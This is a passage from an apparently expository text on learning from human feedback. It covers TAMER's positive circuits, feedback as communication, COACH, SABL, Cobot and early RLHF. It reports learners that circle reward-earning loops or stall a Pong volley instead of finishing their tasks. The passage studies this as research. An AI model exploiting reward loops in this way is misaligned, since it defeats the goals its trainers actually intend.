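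Wanting to give advice can't be the whole explanation, because the trainers of TAMER programs were just as positive. Knox and Stone added up the recorded rewards and punishments from each of 27 people who had trained programs to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them to drive the Mountain Car. Of the 46, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs couldn't clear even ten lines in a game, and many of those averaged less than one, but their trainers still gave them more reward than punishment.

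A surplus of praise is harmless to TAMER, which only has to rank the actions in each state correctly, but it matters to a learner that adds up future reward.

### A loop worth more than the goal

The trouble comes from what Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*, a loop of actions that earns net reward on every lap. Suppose a program can walk in a circle that earns 0.5 a step on average. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, circling for ever is worth

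$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

The program could instead walk to the goal, where it gets a single reward of 10 on the fifth step and the run ends. That reward is worth $10\gamma^4$.

| Discount factor | Circling for ever | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Of these four discount factors, only 0.9 makes finishing worth more than looping. At 0.99, the loop is worth five times as much as the goal. Without discounting, the loop's value is infinite, so no finite reward for finishing can match it.

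The bottom rows show that short-sightedness alone doesn't solve the problem. At discount factors of 0.5 and below, the reward of 10 is too far away to count for much, and the learner again chooses the loop. A short-sighted learner reaches the goal only if its trainer also rewards the steps toward it more than the steps of the loop. TAMER works because its trainers do this, but it also makes the method laborious.

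A trainer can create a positive circuit even if she judges every step correctly. In the corridor of five cells, where reaching the mat ends the run, suppose she gives 1 for each step towards the mat and −0.5 for each step away from it. Stepping forward and back then earns a net 0.5, and the learner can repeat this indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner in cell 4 gets 1 for stepping on the mat, but about 2.1 for pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever. Pacing earns more whenever the discount factor is above about 0.82. A myopic learner in the same cell compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and −0.5, and steps on the mat.

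Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles for the same reason. Potential-based bonuses were designed to prevent this by summing to zero over any loop. A designer can choose bonuses that cancel, but a trainer pressing keys would have to punish every backward step exactly as much as she rewarded the forward one, around every possible loop. Knox and Stone suspected this would be "severely unnatural for a trainer".

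### Good trainers, bad results

To see whether positive circuits occur in practice, Knox and Stone used reward models from the 19 people who had trained the Mountain Car. Each model was a learned function that predicted how much approval one trainer would give for any action in any position. Knox and Stone kept the models fixed and had a new program learn from each one at 15 discount factors, from 0 to 1. For each model and discount factor, the program made 4,000 attempts at the hill, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

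At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top in time by the end of training. At 0.99, so did 18 of them. The programs often drove well at first and got worse as they learned more. They did learn from the trainers' approval, since under all 19 models the program collected more predicted reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the programs at a discount factor of 1, and each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

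But these people had trained a myopic program and had presumably adapted to it. Someone training a far-sighted program might notice the circling and change her feedback, so in the next experiment people trained a program that already used the discount factor being tested. The trainers, recruited online, had to teach a cartoon robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route to this goal took 19 moves. Each trainer's robot used one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1), and training stopped after five arrivals at the goal or 300 moves.

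The robot had a map of the maze and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so it nearly always chose the move that would bring the most approval it could foresee. If such a robot fails to reach the water, the fault lies in its objective, because it is maximising that objective well.

Success became rarer as the discount factor rose and future reward was given more weight. Of the 42 trainers whose results counted, 35 had created at least one loop in the maze that earned the robot more reward than punishment. A robot that weighted all future reward equally would have circled such a loop forever. Even among the trainers who gave mostly punishment, half had left one. The seven trainers who left none had given fewer than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

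The trainers tried to adapt. With a myopic robot, all of them gave more reward than punishment, but with discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment. One person, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, wrote that the reward key got little response and that only the punishment key worked. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that did. We wouldn't expect this of a dog, and it makes sense only once we take the loops into account.

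Earlier designers had avoided the problem without identifying it. When a program learns from a coded reward, its discount factor is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone found values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9 in earlier systems that learned from a person, after writing to some of the researchers for unpublished figures. One system, which controlled an artificial arm, used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier account of these two experiments, Knox and Stone suspected that the best discount factor for most tasks of this kind was 0.

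### A task that doesn't end

One way to remove the loops is to make all feedback negative. The program then does best by finishing as soon as possible, because finishing stops the punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a good one. In a later version of the maze, they added a black pit that also ended the run and was closer to the start than the water. A robot that gets only punishment in this maze should head for the pit.

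Their other remedy changes what happens at the goal and leaves the trainer's feedback as it is. Reaching the goal normally ends the run, and no approval earned afterwards counts towards the decision to go there. A program that receives steady praise therefore loses future praise by finishing. If reaching the goal instead returns the program to the start, where the same trainer will give it more praise, it loses nothing by finishing.

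In the corridor, this means that stepping on the mat takes the learner back to cell 1. If the trainer gives 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, the best policy is now to walk forward for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth 10 from any cell, far more than pacing. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step also no longer changes which policy is best, because no policy can end the run and so all of them gain equally.

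Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well. Those at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, but the difference was not reliable. Robots that got more praise no longer did worse. Success was less common at a discount factor of 1, as expected, because endless rewards add up to infinity whether the robot earns them quickly or slowly.

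To test whether a high discount factor had a benefit despite the equal success, the researchers took the robots that had learned to reach the water five times within 300 moves and changed the problem. First they started the robots from each of ten cells off their usual routes. The higher the discount factor, the more often the robots found the water, and at 0.99, 18 of 19 found it from all ten cells. Some robots may have explored more of these cells during training, which makes the comparison less reliable.

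Then they put an obstacle two cells short of the goal, so the robot had to find another way round. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 reached the water within 100 moves. Only 1 of 14 did at 0.9, 1 of 12 at a discount factor of 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

A myopic robot has learned only which move its trainer likes best in each cell. When the obstacle blocks that move, nothing it has learned helps it find a detour. A far-sighted robot has also learned that approval lies beyond the obstacle, and it can use its map to work out a new route. TAMER gave up this advantage by leaving all the foresight to the trainer. Knox and Stone thought that a far-sighted program might eventually find better solutions than its trainer knew of. But more than half of their best group still failed the test, so the robots' knowledge of the goal was patchy.

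### When the program updates only what is nearby

A maze of 30 cells is small enough for a program to recalculate every cell many times between moves. Most interesting tasks are far too large for this, so programs concentrate on situations they could soon reach. Knox and Stone built a version of their robot that, before each move, simulated many 40-step walks from its current cell and updated the values of the cells it passed through. Cells near the robot got many updates, and distant ones got few or none.

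All the robots in this experiment had a discount factor of 0.99. Letting the task continue after the goal removed their reason to avoid it, but they now had trouble reaching it. Robots that updated the whole maze took an average of 93 moves to reach the water for the first time, while those that favoured nearby cells took 272.

Knox and Stone again blame the trainers' praise, but for a different reason. Every cell starts with a value of 0. Since most feedback is positive, the cells around the robot soon have values above 0, while those it hasn't considered stay at 0. The robot therefore stays among the familiar cells, where more praise raises their values further. The trainer can't correct this by praising the steps near the water, because the robot never takes them. In the researchers' maps of the learned values, cells far from where the robot had been were often still at 0, which fits this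 account.

One remedy is to start every cell with a high value so that the robot tries the unfamiliar ones. But it would then spend much of the session doing things its trainer had just told it not to do, and she might conclude that it couldn't learn. Knox and Stone suggest starting from something like the average reward instead, but they didn't test this.

The Mountain Car results were more mixed. The researchers reran the 19 reward models with a program that also favoured nearby situations, this time returning the car to the start whenever it reached the top. At discount factors of 0.3 and above, the program did better than when reaching the top had ended the attempt, and at 0.99 it took about 150 fewer steps per attempt. However, its performance fell steadily as the discount factor rose beyond 0.7 and was poor above 0.9.

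In the maze with the black pit, when reaching the water or the pit ended the run, the robots that planned badly succeeded more often than those that planned well. This is probably because the good planners found the rewarding loop and stayed in it, while the poor planners missed the loop and sometimes reached the water by accident. As Knox and Stone put it, "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". A more capable learner therefore won't necessarily make up for a badly chosen objective, and may make the results worse.

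Knox and Stone recommend a myopic learner for practical use and a far-sighted learner in a continuing task for research. They tested only two simple tasks, with feedback given through one pair of keys, and they warn that different instructions or a different way of giving feedback could change the results. Regardless of those details, the basic arithmetic applies whenever a program adds up approval over a long future, the approval is mostly positive, and finishing the job ends the approval.

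The people training these programs brought the preference for praise with them; the designers did not copy it from dog trainers. The designers kept a punishment key, which a strict clicker trainer would not use. They changed the learner, first by making it give little weight to future rewards and then by letting the task continue after it reached the goal. The second change makes the program's situation more like that of a dog in a lesson. A dog that finishes a spin can still earn biscuits from its trainer, so it has no reason to put off finishing.

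## Feedback as a comment on progress rather than a quantity to maximise

Knox and Stone let a program add up its trainer's approval, then changed the task so that this did no harm. Other researchers questioned whether a program should add up approval at all. When an owner says "Good dog!", she may be giving the dog something it wants or telling it that it has just done the right thing. If praise is a reward, the dog should collect as much of it as possible, but if praise is information, the dog should work out what its owner wants and do that, and hearing the same praise again doesn't help it.

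### Praise as payment or as information

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed an experiment to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. A *reward-maximising* learner adds up present and future feedback, like any program with a discount factor well above 0. An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy its teacher wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer paper from 2019, write this learner's belief in a possible target policy $\pi^*$ as

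$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The learner starts with some belief in each policy, $P(\pi^*)$, and multiplies it by the probability that a teacher who wanted that policy would have given the feedback the learner received. Praise for a step therefore supports every policy that includes it. More praise for the same step only makes the learner surer that the teacher wants that step, so the learner gains nothing by circling back to repeat it.

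The experiment used a virtual dog in a three-by-three yard of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. A four-step path to the house runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The researchers showed 39 people 24 single steps, one for each possible move, and told them that each step came from a different dog. People rated every step on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

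A teacher who rewards right steps and punishes wrong ones creates a positive circuit in this yard, meaning a loop whose total feedback is above zero. The dog earns three rewards by walking up, up and right along the path. It then gets two punishments for walking down through two garden tiles, and another reward for stepping left out of the garden to where it started. The feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that wanted praise would therefore have good reason to keep repeating the loop and never go indoors. 35 of the people also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and then four praises than nothing at all, so they hadn't simply misjudged what a dog would put up with.

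The 2019 analysis found two common patterns. Fifteen people rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as an action-signalling learner needs. Sixteen others rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that this second group may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the whole task. The second group's feedback is even worse for a reward-maximising learner, which can earn praise by pacing up and down the path.

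Shocks and treats are standard reinforcers, while scolding and praise are ordinary ways of communicating, so mixing them on one scale might have confused people. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half of whom could use only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and half only scolding and praise. In the two groups, 36 and 35 of the 40 people created a positive circuit, so people apparently used biscuits much as they used words. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues similarly report that people expected a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the wrongdoer no worse off to work as well as one that leaves the wrongdoer worse off.

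### When the learner exploits its teacher

Judging single steps gives a teacher no chance to respond to progress. In the next experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight "days". The researchers had scripted the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got. Rewards for right steps shrank as the dog got better but stayed positive. On the last day the dog walked the loop through the garden, and 24 of the 37 people still gave it more reward than punishment.

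Another 41 people taught a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. This time the feedback for the loop averaged 0.19, not reliably different from zero, although correct steps along the path still earned about 0.4 each. Tapering praise can therefore remove the loop's net reward, but it takes a long time, and a reward-maximising dog would have found the loop before completing seven perfect days.

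In three further experiments, with 180 people in each, the learners responded to the feedback. Each person taught one of six programs, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling, for ten days of up to ten steps. All six could be taught, since a simulated teacher succeeded with each by giving a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for walking backward or into the garden.

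People taught the action-signalling programs the whole task. The reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path but often stayed there collecting praise instead of going in. People tended to have less success teaching programs that were better at maximising reward. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

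The teachers of reward-maximising programs didn't reduce their praise for the intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. In Knox and Stone's maze, by contrast, most people training the most far-sighted robots ended up punishing more than they rewarded. Knox and Stone's trainers had up to 300 moves to notice the problem, while these teachers had at most 100 steps, which may be too few for people to stop treating praise as information.

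Ho and colleagues think real dogs and children can probably treat feedback as communication, because people so reliably taught the action-signalling programs. But their experiments included no real dogs or children, and people's success in teaching real ones could have other explanations. A short-sighted reward maximiser would also go indoors if its teacher rewarded each right step enough, and so would a dog that expected more biscuits inside. The researchers do cite evidence that dogs, unlike wolves, are sensitive to signs that a person is trying to communicate, such as eye contact.

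Ho and colleagues describe more direct evidence for human learners, from experiments by Meyer and others. People took praise as a good sign when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability, but when they thought the teacher did know it, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. They apparently compared the feedback with what the teacher could expect of them. An action-signalling learner doesn't make this comparison, because it treats a step as either right or wrong.

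### The same step, praised and punished

In the eight-day experiment, teachers' ratings of the scripted dog's ability closely tracked its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. They were less good at judging how much it improved from one day to the next.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether a learner's ability changes the feedback people give it. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

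The dog behaved as described on its first two runs. On the third run every dog took the detour, so everyone judged the same first step, using a slider that ran from −50 to 50.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had been watching a bad dog praised the step, and the rest punished it. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that its sign or size for the same action changes with how well the learner already behaves. TAMER assumes that feedback doesn't change in this way. If a trainer praises a detour on Monday and punishes it on Thursday, TAMER raises and then lowers its prediction of the feedback, as if one of the two judgements had been a mistake.

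Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the others, and people within it disagreed widely. The experiment therefore shows that a poor record can lead people to praise an action they would otherwise punish. It doesn't show that people punish a good dog's lapse more than an average dog's lack of progress, and on average they punished the lapse slightly less.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful, and describe three ways trainers might use it. They can taper praise as the learner takes up a good action, or grade feedback by how much better or worse the behaviour has become. They can also reward a halfway behaviour while it is an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better.

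The paper presents these strategies as versions of reinforcement schedules and cites a textbook on behaviour modification, so the borrowing is documented. It is loose, though, because Skinner's schedules determine which responses get food, not how much food each one gets. The third strategy is close to shaping with a rising criterion, as in the spin lesson, except that the trainer in that lesson only stopped clicking for the quarter turn and didn't punish it.

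A single formula produces all three strategies. The *advantage* of an action is the value of taking it, minus the value of doing what the learner usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return it can expect from taking that action and then following its policy. Suppose a learner can choose among three actions with values of 0, 5 and 10, and already acts as well as possible everywhere else, so that these values stay fixed. The table gives the advantage of each action for three learners with different habits.

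| Action | Learner always takes the worst action | Always takes the middle one | Always takes the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (value 0) | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Middle (value 5) | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Best (value 10) | +10 | +5 | 0 |

A beginner receives +10 for the best action and an expert receives nothing for it, so praise tapers off as the learner improves. Within each column, bigger improvements are rewarded more and bigger lapses are penalised more. The middle action earns +5 when the learner is stuck on the worst action and −5 when it has mastered the best, with a smooth change in between. For example, a learner that takes the worst and middle actions equally often has an average value of 2.5, so it receives +2.5 for the middle action.

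In the earlier corridor of five cells, when each cell's potential was its true value, the combined reward was 0 for a correct move and −0.19 for a step back from cell 4. These rewards were the advantages of those moves for a learner that had mastered the corridor. Potential-based bonuses and advantages both measure an outcome against what the learner could already expect, but a designer fixes the potential in advance, while the advantage changes as the learner improves.

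People's feedback doesn't match the formula exactly. An "alright" dog that takes its usual detour is neither improving nor getting worse, so its step has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had ignored two runs of feedback, or were punishing the step just because it was wrong. Right steps also still earned praise after seven perfect days, when their advantage would have been zero. People seem to be judging both whether the dog is making progress and whether the step was right.

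### COACH: a person in place of the critic

*Actor-critic* methods split a reinforcement learner into two parts. The actor is the policy, whose adjustable numbers determine how likely each action is. The critic estimates values and, after each action, sends the actor a temporal-difference error, which on average equals the action's advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if human feedback also resembles the advantage, a person can replace the critic. They called the resulting method COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans.

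After feedback $f_{t+1}$, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi(s_t,a_t)}\,f_{t+1}$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the direction of change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that most increases the probability of the action just taken. Praise moves the parameters in that direction and punishment moves them the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the strength of the feedback and the learning rate $\alpha$. Dividing by the action's probability stops common actions from getting more weight just because they are taken more often.

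If the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. It also converges if the trainer adds the same amount of praise to every action in a given state, because the extra praise cancels out on average. The guarantee does not cover feedback that differs from the advantage in other ways, as people's feedback did in the detour experiment.

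COACH and TAMER respond differently to weak positive feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a task in which a robot had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it with TAMER, using a rapid burst of rewards for staying. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward.

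TAMER uses a single reward to correct its prediction. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 4 for moving, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for staying. If the update closes half the gap between prediction and reward, the prediction for staying falls to 3, and moving now has the higher prediction. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely, so a trainer can taper her praise without undoing what she taught.

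The version for robots also has to deal with late feedback. It credits each press to what the robot was doing six steps earlier, which is 0.198 seconds for a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds. People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so this delay matches only the fastest responses. COACH therefore also uses *eligibility traces*, fading records of recent actions. At each step it multiplies the trace by a number $\lambda$ just below 1 and adds the latest action. Feedback then adjusts the policy in the direction of the whole trace.

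The trainer can choose between two traces. The ordinary rewards and punishments, +1 and −1, use $\lambda = 0.95$, so an action one second before the credited step has about a fifth of that step's weight. A special reward of +4 uses $\lambda = 0.9999$, so an action one minute before the credited step still has 83% of the weight, and one press can reward an entire performance.

### A robot that followed a pink ball

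MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing, and the trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller. He or she (one of the paper's authors) taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approach the ball when it is far away, and back off when it is near;
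- back away from the ball when it is near, and turn away when it is far;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, including the time to check that it worked. For the back-and-forth behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot travelled between them.

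The trainer used luring to teach the last behaviour. AIBO followed red objects because Sony had programmed it to, but the TurtleBot first had to learn to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single reward of +4 for turning towards the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. After that the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. This resembles the target training that Peterson thought a modern trainer would have used with Agnes the Dalmatian.

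TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. It tended to forget old lessons as it learned new ones, so after learning about the cylinder, the robot drifted off course on its way back to the ball. Luring failed because TAMER applies feedback only to actions in the last fraction of a second and can't reward a long sequence.

The comparison is weaker evidence about trainers in general, because the only trainer was an expert who knew how COACH worked and tapered and graded the feedback in a way that COACH could use but TAMER would handle incorrectly. Someone who kept praising at full strength might have got better results from TAMER, though with more work. The results are also qualitative, with no count of attempts or failures, and the researchers built the image features by hand.

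### What silence means

If praise tapers to nothing when a learner has mastered a task, silence means the learner is doing well, whereas in the spin lesson a missing click means the dog should try something else. TAMER and COACH avoid having to interpret silence by leaving the learner unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed a program that infers what silence means from the trainer's habits. They treat feedback as communication that depends on both the behaviour the trainer wants and her teaching strategy. Their method, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), models how often the trainer gives explicit praise and punishment, and can learn these rates.

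The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on how often she praises right actions and punishes wrong ones. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of right actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones, so she is silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence lowers the chance that it was right to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Another trainer praises 10% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, so her silence raises the chance to about 82%. A program that ignores silence discards this information.

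SABL thus lets some trainers use silence as dog trainers do. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it still assumes policy-independent feedback. A trainer who at first praises most correct actions may stop once the learner is reliable. Her silence then means "carry on", but a program that learned her habits early in the lesson would take it as a sign of error.

Cobot, a program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, learned from people who were free to stop giving feedback. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the first reinforcement learners to involve people in training. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people to each other or staying quiet. Users could reward or punish it with explicit commands, and it treated some of the community's usual gestures, such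 as a hug or a spank, as weaker feedback.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that its average reward fell over the five months, which by the usual standard of reinforcement learning meant it was getting worse. Yet Cobot learned to match the preferences of users who had clear ones, and it acted noticeably differently when its most dedicated trainers were present.

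Isbell and colleagues attribute the decline partly to users tiring of jokes and topics they had once enjoyed, and partly to satisfied users who stopped giving feedback. Average reward can't distinguish these causes. If feedback follows the advantage, the average should fall when learning succeeds, because a learner that has mastered its task earns zero.

Fatigue is another possible reason for silence, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. It can't fully explain tapering, because people in the scripted-dog experiments had to respond to every step and still gave smaller rewards over time. However, a tired person might also move a slider less far.

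More feedback from trainers doesn't necessarily help. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER programs to play Tetris. Some saw a graph of the program's performance, others saw a graph of its uncertainty about each move, and the rest saw neither. Both graphs led people to train longer and give more feedback, but the performance graph led to better play and the uncertainty graph led to worse play. Trainers seemed to try to improve whichever measure they saw, so those shown the uncertainty graph may have been reducing uncertainty rather than teaching the program to play well.

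### The easiest virtual dog to teach

Ho's experiments compared action-signalling learners with learners that maximise long-term reward, but not with learners that, like TAMER, maximise only immediate reward. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added that comparison, using data from 749 people and a task that requires the teacher to change her standard.

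In one experiment, a virtual dog stands on the last of four tiles in a row, next to its door, and the teacher has to get it to head for the door from every tile. A dog rewarded straight away for going home would never visit the other tiles, so the teacher has to encourage it to walk away from the door first and then teach it to head back. Each person taught three dogs, for at most 40 steps each, and could see each dog's current preferences on the screen.

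Each dog used one of six learning methods. Four were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, with different discount factors. The other two were simple action-signalling learners, which kept either a running total or an average of the feedback for each action.

| Learner | Dogs taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
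| Q-learning, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, total | 30–33% |
| Action-signalling, average | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the screen, one of which previewed the effect of each possible piece of feedback. The preview made no reliable difference to success. Chuang and colleagues also proved that a perfect teacher who knows how a Q-learner works needs the same number of steps on average to teach it, whatever its discount factor. That average is 11 steps in this task, while people who succeeded needed about 21. The differences in success are therefore evidence about what people expect of a learner, not about which learners are teachable.

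The far-sighted learner did badly again, but the myopic Q-learner beat both action-signalling learners. This complicates the choice between treating feedback as reward and treating it as information, because all three consider only the feedback for the action itself. They differ mainly in how quickly new feedback outweighs old feedback. Suppose a dog has earned +1 four times for walking left, and the teacher now gives −1. The running total falls from 4 to 3 and the average from 1 to 0.6, so a dog guided by either number keeps walking left, and it takes five punishments to push either below zero. The Q-learner gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback, so its estimate drops from about 1 to −0.8 after a single punishment.

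When a teacher changes her standard, the learner has to forget the old one. To check that people had changed their standards, the researchers shuffled the order of each person's feedback for each move and gave it to 1,000 simulated learners, none of which learned the task. The order mattered because people had praised a step early on and punished it later. Any successful teacher of this task has to do that, but the people judging the detour did it without needing to.

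COACH's designers kept the animal trainer's changing standard, for which they cite behavioural psychology, and her use of a lure, for which they cite animal training. But they let the trainer punish old steps that an animal trainer would simply stop rewarding. They dropped the assumption, basic to Skinner's account and to most reinforcement learning, that the learner is working for the reward. Like TAMER's designers, they also dropped silence as a signal.

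## Feedback for language models: comparisons, graded steps and negative examples

COACH's trainer needed less than two minutes to teach a robot to follow a ball, but had to watch the robot the whole time. Nobody can watch a program through thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead asked people to judge a small sample of a program's behaviour, and trained a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest. Other researchers then applied this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to large language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

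### Why people compare clips

Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER and COACH as experiments with real human feedback, but consider those algorithms less similar to their own than some other work. They say TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where a program can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which they considered infeasible for Atari games. They credit their basic approach to Akrour and colleagues, whose programs learned from preferences between whole performances. They credit their way of questioning people to Wilson and colleagues, and cite no work on animal training.

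A documented connection runs from dog trainers to language models through TAMER, but it is weak at that point. Later accounts make it look stronger. Nathan Lambert's slides for his book on RLHF begin the history with TAMER and then move on to Christiano and colleagues. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats preferences as one of several kinds of guidance from human trainers, suited to tasks people find hard to demonstrate or score.

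Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. Comparisons also work when a trainer's standards rise. She may score the same detour differently from one day to the next, but she would always prefer the shortest route over the detour. Pref-GUIDE later converted live ratings into comparisons to deal with the same kind of inconsistency.

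Comparisons had an advantage besides consistency. In one test, a program with access to the true reward supplied either comparisons or scores, both free of errors. On simulated robots, the comparisons still worked much better, probably because the scores varied so much in size that the reward model had trouble fitting them. In Atari games, where the researchers had trimmed the rewards to similar sizes, neither was consistently better.

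### From a choice to a reward

Each clip lasts one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to say which of two was better. The reward model $\hat{r}$ assigns a number to every step, and a clip's total is the sum of its steps. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ with probability

$$\hat{P}\left[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2\right] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

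where $o_t$ is what the program observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip has a 73% chance of winning. When the person does choose it, fitting widens the gap a little. When she chooses the other clip, fitting pushes the totals the other way, and harder, because the model had thought that choice unlikely. Chess ratings follow the same logic, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

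An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward. This training continues while people compare clips of the policy's recent attempts and their choices update the reward model.

Simulated robots learned nearly as well from 700 comparisons as from the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. Christiano and colleagues say this essentially shaped the reward, and the program outperformed a standard learner trained on the game's own score. Like Skinner, the raters rewarded approximations, although nobody had told them about shaping.

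Comparisons also leave out the surplus of praise that sent Knox and Stone's robots round in circles, because a person choosing between two clips can't praise both. Adding 5 to both totals in the example leaves the 73% unchanged, so her choices determine only the differences between rewards, not whether rewards are mostly positive. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. They also hid the ends of runs from the program, because an ending can reveal the goal. With the endings hidden, a little extra reward on every step no longer favours one policy over another, as in Knox and Stone's continuing maze.

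Programs could still fall into loops when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, a program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. Its reward model, trained only on early play, had captured only part of the task. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the program learns, as it does when a trainer teaches a dog.

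*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes training a language model to summarise Reddit posts. People received pairs of summaries in batches and picked the better one in each pair, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model trained against it. The team could then repeat the cycle with new summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model that gives each response a single score. The episode then ends, so the language model can't earn extra reward by repeating a loop of actions.

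### One score for an answer, or one for each step

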